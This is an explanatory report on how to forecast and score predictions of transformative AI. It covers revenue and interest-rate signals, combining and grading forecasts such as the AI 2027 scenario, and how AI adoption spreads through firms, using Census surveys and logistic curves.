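Revenue is better evidence of what customers find useful than of what investors believe, but faster growth in combined revenue may not mean that any company is growing faster. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. OpenAI has been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises automatically as Anthropic's share grows.

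Long-term interest rates provide evidence from people with no stake in a particular AI company. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years.

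A simple calculation shows how strong this signal should be. Suppose there is a chance p that, before a bond pays out in T years, AI makes its owner so rich that the payment hardly matters, or kills them. Buyers should then pay only 1 − p times as much for the bond, which raises its yield:

extra yield per year = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

If investors saw a 50 percent chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years, a 10-year bond should yield an extra 6.9 percentage points a year and a 30-year bond an extra 2.3. With a 10 percent chance, the increases are only 1.1 and 0.4 points. Real yields on 10-year US government bonds were about 2 percent in 2024 and 2025, so bond investors evidently weren't acting as if the chance was 50 percent. But changes in government borrowing and central bank policy could easily hide the effect of a 10 percent chance.

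The argument also assumes that bondholders expect to share in the growth. Someone who fears that AI will take their job and enrich others has a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Borrowing to build data centers pushes rates up, whether or not the borrowers believe in transformative AI. Low rates are therefore moderate evidence that investors don't expect a sudden transformation, and rising rates would be weak evidence that they do. In either case, bond investors may not have thought much about AI.

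### Discounting an interested forecast

Independent forecasters have incentives too. METR needs access to AI companies, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect whether it gets access in future. One member of its Anthropic team had received a job offer from the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario with 2027 in its title, while a prominent skeptic may find it equally awkward to move to an earlier date. Safety organizations can raise money more easily if danger seems near. Disclosing such interests helps, but a forecaster should apply the same procedure to everyone:

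1. Find the original wording, and write down the event, the deadline and the probability. If the speaker gave no probability, try a strong and a weak reading.
2. Identify the audience, and ask what the speaker gains if that audience believes in faster or slower progress.
3. Estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true, and if it were false. The ratio is the strength of the evidence.
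4. Look for actions that would be a mistake if the speaker didn't believe the forecast. Give little weight to spending that would pay off anyway.
5. Check the forecast against data that the speaker doesn't control, and against milestones due within a year.
6. Count repetitions by the same company as one piece of evidence.

Anthropic's public statements in August are an example. Suppose a reader initially gave a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the company's pace of progress had doubled. A company with a threshold at 2 would almost always write "not yet by a factor of 2" if the pace was clearly lower, and perhaps half the time if it had just passed 2. The statement therefore only halves the odds, to 1 to 8. Anthropic also admitted to less confidence, which goes against its interest. If it was six times as likely to admit this if the pace had doubled as if it had not, the odds rise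 to 6 to 8, or 43 percent. If it was only three times as likely, the chance is 27 percent, still above the initial 20 percent.

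## Combining forecasts and scoring them against outcomes

Trend lines, growth models, surveys and company statements usually give different dates for the same event. To combine them, forecasters usually take a weighted mixture of the methods' probability distributions, because picking only the most convincing date would discard whatever the other methods got right.

### Mixing three methods

A mixture averages probabilities, not dates:

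P(by date) = w1 × P1 + w2 × P2 + w3 × P3

The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much the forecaster trusts each method. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project mixed its uplift, time horizon and revenue methods this way to forecast the Automated Coder, giving uplift the most weight. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

| Method | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2034 |
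|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 0.5 | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Time horizon | 0.3 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Revenue | 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Mixture | 1 | 28% | 58% | 83% |

If the probability between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029 is spread evenly, the mixture's median is June 2029. Uplift contributes 20 of the 28 points for 2027, so the uplift estimate is the one most worth examining for someone worried about early arrival.

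Averaging the dates themselves works badly when methods disagree widely. If one method gives 2028 and another gives 2060, their average is 2044, which may be unlikely under both methods. An equal mixture keeps both possibilities. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 26 percent for 2027 in this example. But if any method gives an event zero probability, the combined probability is also zero, however little weight that method has.

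### Methods that share data

Kokotajlo's three methods gave him nearly the same date in August, but how much confidence this agreement should add depends on how much the methods share. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, or odds of 1 to 4, and each method's result is three times as probable if one arrives by then as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 87 percent if the results are independent, because the odds are multiplied by 27, but only to 43 percent if all three reflect the same burst of progress and so count as roughly one result.

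The three methods overlap considerably. The uplift estimate includes a correction based on Anthropic's ECI trend, the revenue method converts ECI scores into revenue, and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The same person also sets every parameter, and the AI Futures Project admits that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

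Kokotajlo also compared the pace of events with the AI 2027 scenario, and that comparison pointed to mid-2027 or early 2028. But he co-wrote the scenario, so this isn't outside evidence either. He became slightly more confident in his forecast and moved it one month earlier, which seems about right given how much the evidence overlaps.

### Allowing for errors in the models

Methods can also agree because they all leave out the same thing. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent. A forecaster can make such an adjustment explicit with an error term:

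P = (1 − e) × P(from the model) + e × P(if the model is wrong)

Halstead's figures follow from assuming a 20 percent chance that the model is wrong and, if it is wrong, a 20 percent chance that an Automated Coder arrives by 2030 and a 40 percent chance that it arrives by 2035. These assumptions are a reconstruction, but they are easier to debate than a general feeling that the model is overconfident.

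Halstead and Lifland both expected unknown errors to make the date later. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised them by pointing to an earlier date. Forecasters who allow for model error should therefore add probability to early dates as well as late ones.

Past forecasts can help set the size of the allowance. Todd made five formal forecasts for the LEAP panel in 2025, and three of the outcomes have fallen or seem likely to fall inside his intervals. If those were 80 percent intervals and his errors follow a bell curve, this record suggests the intervals should have been about 1.5 times as wide. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of five outcomes inside such intervals about a quarter of the time, so five questions are too few to show whether his were too narrow.

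### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The two most common, written here as penalties so that lower is better, are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026. His Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, and his logarithmic score is −ln 0.07, or 2.66.

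| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 7% | 0.86 | 2.66 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 7 percent can expect a Brier score of 0.065 by saying so, 0.070 by saying zero and 0.082 by saying 20 percent. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors more heavily. Had Todd said 1 percent, his Brier score would have been only slightly worse, but his logarithmic score would have been 73 percent worse. The logarithmic score is more useful for judging forecasts of early arrival, because the difference between 1 and 7 percent matters a great deal to someone deciding whether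 to prepare.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor skill, since events with a 7 percent chance do happen. Scores for different deadlines also aren't comparable. The LEAP experts' median of 60 percent for a Millennium problem by 2040 gives a Brier score of 0.16, far better than Todd's. But if the yearly probability was constant, that forecast implies only about a 13 percent chance by the end of 2027, which would score about 0.76, so most of the apparent difference in skill comes from the deadline.

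### Scoring by pace while the event is still open

Scoring rules reveal very little about a forecast of transformative AI until it arrives. Suppose one person gave it a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1 percent. If it doesn't arrive by then, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent. A grader can learn more by checking how fast the intermediate steps are happening:

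pace = time the scenario took to reach today's level ÷ time that has actually passed

If a measure takes 12 months to reach the level that a scenario had after nine, its pace is 75 percent. Assuming the pace stays constant, the new date for a later event is

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

AI 2027 starts in April 2025 and puts full coding automation 21 months later, at the beginning of 2027. At 75 percent of that pace, automation would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 60 percent it would arrive in March 2028, and at 90 percent in March 2027.

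In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow, they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

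The individual results varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. The 80 percent time horizon grew at 104 percent of the expected pace measured against a central run of the 2025 timelines model, but at 66 percent measured against the line on the published chart, which contained an error.

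The overall figure also depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

By August the estimated pace was 70 to 90 percent. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the forecasters dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been poor. Events had also differed from the scenario in ways that a pace doesn't measure. For example, the scenario has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project saw no sign of that.

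Uplift is the least reliable part of the grading because nobody can observe it directly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that uplift's very low pace score of 17 percent came mostly from a lower estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large shift within a year probably reflects revised estimates as much as changes in actual progress.

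In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. He and his coauthors should therefore have expected somewhat slower progress, so a pace below 100 percent doesn't mean that they were too optimistic.

### What each group got right and wrong

Todd compared forecasts with progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, experts less so, and company leaders had predicted it slightly too early. He suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, it would have worked well to assume six to 18 months.

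| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
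| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although at low scores a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Forecasts of economic effects were more accurate, as most people correctly expected little change in output or employment by now.

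Some forecasters also did well on capabilities. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people who follow AI closely made one-year forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

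Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had settled five prominent predictions and marked only one as correct, a forecast of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. But five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions. It also marks a prediction that comes true a few months late as wrong, whereas Todd asks how late it was. The size of the error matters for planning, because a leader whose dates are reliably six months too early is more useful than a panel whose dates are decades too late.

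### Mathematics

The largest known error of that kind concerns mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, AI Impacts' 2023 respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. When AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for the harder milestone was about 2054.

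In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Navier–Stokes result came less than two years after the researchers gave their median forecast, which was about 28 years too late. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the result, in July 2025, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

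In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters and a stricter target, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Journals are slow, so the question may stay open long after mathematicians accept the result. Cotra had similar trouble scoring a forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided she was wrong, but she then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

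Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers and judged the forecasts about right overall. Moving every survey date earlier would have made them less accurate.

### When revision is updating and when it is noise

The AI Futures Project has published its forecast revisions in unusual detail. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

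| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026, Kokotajlo also moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland moved his from mid-2030 to January 2030. In November the group's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. If their distributions have the usual shape, their medians are within a few years of that date. Kokotajlo's forecast moved about two and a half years later and then back, so it is now close to where it started. Several newspapers exaggerated the first shift by comparing his old most likely year, 2027, with a new median.

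Forecasters can reasonably revise often, but they should be unable to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that each was too small. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 by April 2025. If each of those five revisions had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been 1 in 32.

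Too much movement is a sign of noise. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly until the question resolves, then on average

sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

If a forecast starts at 50 percent, the sum of its squared changes should average 0.25, including the last jump to 0 or 100 percent. A 10-point change adds only 0.01, but three 30-point swings add 0.27, which is more than the average. A single forecast can exceed the average by luck, but someone whose forecasts exceed it on most questions is overreacting.

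By this standard, the general mood about AI has been noisy. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin argues that opinion swung widely while AI steadily became more useful. He gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The faster trend on capability measures continued through 2025, so with hindsight much of that year's move to later dates was a mistake. But there were good reasons for some of it. Lifland moved his forecast two years later in July, partly because he had corrected errors in his model and partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

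Forecasters can also overreact to a strong result. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra responded to Claude Opus 4.6 by raising her estimate of the 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to over 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was much closer to her original forecast. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks and Cotra doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons.

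The November 2026 revision is based on more than mood, but most of the evidence comes from one assessment of one company. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports on experts who now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If several of them changed their forecasts after reading the same assessment, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. A forecaster can guard against reacting to noise by writing down beforehand which results would change the forecast and by how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland at least publish their reasons for each revision, so others can check whether it followed from new data, a corrected mistake or a changed guess.

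### Why the record supports only limited conclusions

Todd's ranking of the groups covers a year and a half, and most of the misses in that period occurred because the faster trend continued. The errors on mathematics, software and revenue are therefore closer to one mistake than to several. Anyone who habitually gives high numbers scores well in such a period, and a slowdown could have put the superforecasters first. The ranking also relies on questions that could be settled quickly, so it covers benchmarks and revenue more than judgement, physical work or social effects.

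Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill on short, precise questions carries over to long, vague ones. There is no evidence on whether AGI forecasts should give more weight to AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2015 analysis of 95 predicted dates for AI. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

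Very few detailed forecasts made several years ahead can be checked against outcomes yet. The best known is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten described as a basically reasonable history of the following four years. That is impressive, but anyone who searches old forecasts for a success will probably find one. Cotra's biological anchors report was just as detailed, and it badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

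Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became an industry plan. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the curve. Predictions of early AGI may attract money and staff that bring it closer, while predictions of late arrival may encourage complacency. A warning can delay what it predicts. Along with their November dates, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier development. If governments agree to one, a grader could score only the predictions that came due before it began.

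### RAND's case for independent validation

Most influential AI forecasting models come from a single team or person. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody outside these teams has systematically reproduced the results, looked for coding errors or tested other assumptions. Climate and economic modelers do this routinely. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the models' main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives. Such checks could have caught the error in AI 2027's time-horizon chart before publication.

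They also want the checkers to be independent of the companies whose progress they measure. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. One of the largest misses in Todd's comparison was also on FrontierMath. Leaked answers can't explain AI's success on problems that nobody had solved, but they could have inflated the earlier scores that forecasters extrapolated. In another case, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released.

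Sarma and colleagues recommend dividing this work among universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it doesn't depend on one funder or institution. They concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of these investments wouldn't mature in time to be useful. Some of the work can be done without a new institution. For example, the AI Futures Project already publishes its predictions and their outcomes in a spreadsheet, and an outsider could regrade the predictions in a few days.

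## From first capability to widespread use

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, yet it has hardly affected output or employment so far. The date when AI can do something may be years before the date when people commonly use it to do that. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first demonstration to general use, therefore needs a forecast of its own:

date of common use = date of first capability + delay before a usable product + time for use to spread

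*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes four steps: researchers invent a method, developers build a product with it, people and firms choose to use the product, and organizations, laws and norms change to fit it. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches the first step with benchmarks, the second with uplift studies, the third with surveys of use and the fourth with economic indicators. Training compute and time horizons, like benchmarks, measure only the first step.

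### Why a working capability stays unused

A system that can do a task once may still fail too often to be worth using. If a job has 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes without an error only 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Failures also tend to come in situations that tests leave out. According to the magazine Prospect, for example, unusual road situations delayed self-driving cars for years, and hospital tools for predicting sepsis often failed in real use.

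Reliability also affects cost. Suppose a person does a task for $60. An AI attempt costs $10, checking it takes $20 of someone's time, and the person redoes every failure. The expected cost with AI is

$10 + $20 + (1 − success rate) × $60

At 50 percent success this comes to $60, so the AI saves nothing, and at 90 percent it comes to $36. The price of the AI itself usually delays widespread use only briefly. If prices keep falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, an AI that costs 100 times too much will become affordable in two to three years. The cost of checking falls more slowly because it is mostly the cost of people's time.

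Copying software is almost free, but every running copy needs chips. The first TED-AI might therefore need about five times the country's AI computing capacity to do every remote job it could do. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the shortage would last about a year.

Companies then have to connect the AI to their records, decide what it may do without asking, and teach their staff to work with it. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help with this, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). The largest gains may also need complementary investment in new equipment, training and ways of organizing work, which firms usually make over years.

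Other delays have little to do with the quality of the AI. A law may require a licensed person to sign, or make that person liable for the AI's mistakes. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. An AI might design a drug in a day, but doctors would still have to follow patients for months or years to find out whether it worked. Some customers also prefer people. Chess programs have been beating the best players since the 1990s, but spectators still watch human tournaments.

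Radiology is the standard warning against predicting employment from AI capabilities alone. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the projected growth to any particular ability in which radiologists still outperform AI.

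### The part of a job that stays slow

Even when AI does most of a job extremely fast, the rest limits the gain. If a share b of the work can't be sped up and AI does the remainder s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ s)

| Share that can't be sped up | Rest done 10 times as fast | Rest done 100 times as fast | Rest done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
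| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a tenth of a job can't be sped up, the whole job speeds up at most tenfold. Once that slow part takes up most of the time, making the AI ten times faster hardly helps, which is one reason a large jump in capability can have a small effect on the economy.

The limit affects waiting time and labor differently. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and six of those are trials, instant research would still leave a six-year wait. But if AI takes over nine tenths of an accountant's work, the accountant can spend all their time on the remaining tenth and serve ten times as many clients, provided there are enough clients. Better AI may also shrink the share of work left to people, and halving that share from 10 to 5 percent doubles the maximum speed-up.

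### What the surveys count as use

Published rates of AI adoption by businesses range from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, mostly because they measure different things. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms whether they have used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives recent results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights the answers by employment. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census data with payment records from Ramp, a company card provider, and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) adds a survey of individuals.

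| Measure | Who is in it | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, September–October 2026 | US firms | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census, November 2025–January 2026 | US firms, weighted by employment | Any business function in the past two weeks | 32% (18% unweighted) |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
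| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive reports active use | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Population survey, November 2025 | US individuals | Using generative AI for work | About 41% |

The Census figure is the best guide to firms in general, most of which are small. McKinsey's better reflects large companies, since 36 percent of its respondents work for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Large firms also report more use in the Census data, where Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives Ramp's figure as "more than half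 of all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only a sample that may not be typical.

Forecasters who combine survey data from before and after a change in wording can mistake that change for a rise in AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes, up from 3.7 percent in September 2023. It then asked about use in "any business function", and the rate jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

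None of these rates measures how much work AI does. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The share of work tasks done with AI assistance was similarly low, at 5.7 percent at the end of 2025, and Todd forecasts 12 percent by 2027. The number of ChatGPT users is also a poor measure of AI use at work, because more than 70 percent of consumer ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work, according to OpenAI's 2025 study.

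### Effects on jobs and output

The measured effects on employment are still small. In the Census survey covering the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. These answers are noisy. Two years earlier, 5.4 percent of firms reported a change, although only about 5 percent reported using AI under the narrower question. The survey also counts firms, not jobs, so a few very large employers could cut many positions without changing these percentages much.

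Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Even the productivity gain the executives expected would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, far too little to count as transformative.

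We would expect small effects at this level of use. Narayanan estimates that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of US work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both ends imply that AI saved a quarter of each assisted hour. The upper end is less than half of a normal year's productivity growth and would be hard to detect in national statistics. If AI assisted half of all hours and still saved a quarter of each, productivity would rise by about 12.5 percent, or 1.2 percent a year if the change took a decade. A much larger effect requires AI that does whole tasks instead of helping with them.

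AI also doesn't save time on every task. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. A firm that hasn't yet learned which tasks AI can do well may gain little overall.

### The adoption curve

Use of a new technology often follows a logistic curve. It spreads slowly while few people know it, faster as they copy one another, and slowly again once most likely users have it:

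share using it = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. Use reaches 10 percent of the ceiling when k × (t − m) equals −ln 9 and 90 percent when it equals ln 9, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 2 × ln 9 ÷ k, or about 4.4/k. That is 8.8 years if k is 0.5 a year and 2.9 years if k is 1.5 a year.

As with capability trends, early data barely constrain the ceiling. They also leave k uncertain, because a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint initially looks much like one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. In the Census series with the new wording, use rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September 2026. Each curve below passes exactly through both points.

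| Assumed ceiling | k per year | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Share in September 2027 | Reaches 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of firms | 1.37 | 3.2 years | 28% | Spring 2027 |
| 50% of firms | 0.69 | 6.4 years | 33% | End of 2029 |
| All firms | 0.50 | 8.7 years | 35% | Spring 2033 |

The data points in between hardly help distinguish the three curves. For late April 2026, the curves give between 20.9 and 21.6 percent, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 19.8 percent, below all three. Another year of data might rule out the 30 percent ceiling, but it would barely help distinguish the other two curves.

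The older series, which Allen reports grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025, offers a rough check. Since it ended near 10 percent of firms, k was between about 0.56 and 0.70 for any ceiling from 30 to 100 percent of firms. If both kinds of use spread at a similar speed, a ceiling of at least half of firms fits better than 30 percent. But these curves describe firms that use AI for anything at all. Firms have barely begun to use AI that does a whole job unsupervised, so hardly any of that adoption curve can be observed yet.

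Short-run movements can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data under the title "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison redrew it a year later and found that adoption had risen steadily among firms of every size since the survey question changed.

For forecasting AI use over the next few months, firms' own plans are a better guide than a fitted curve. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. Plans were less accurate in 2023. TechInformed reports a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison in which firms surveyed in the third quarter of that year expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025,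 just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects that take decades to arrive. They think the main limits are people's habits, organizations, safety requirements and law. Better models don't remove these limits, so their forecast doesn't assume that AI progress will stall.

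The electrification of factories shows how such limits work. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. Larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, often in a new building. Electric motors supplied roughly 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1900 and half of it around 1920. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a growth rate k of about 0.15 per year and takes about 30 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

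Computers followed a similar course. American offices bought them in large numbers during the 1980s, but productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. In one version of this pattern, which economists call the productivity J-curve, firms spend heavily on training and reorganization before the benefits appear, so measured productivity is flat or falls before it rises. The lack of a visible effect from AI today is therefore compatible with either a large or a small effect later.

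Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI enters workplaces that earlier technology has already made efficient. The parts of a job that AI does well are often no longer the bottleneck, and regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. In some fields, competition cancels out the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many pages, the court doesn't necessarily reach a better or faster decision.

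### The case for years

Factory owners had to wait for wiring and new motors before they could use electricity, whereas an AI company can give every customer a new model on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people don't necessarily use a capability they have access to. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. But this example also supports the case for fast adoption. Use rose dramatically within days once GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically, even though users' habits had looked stubborn.

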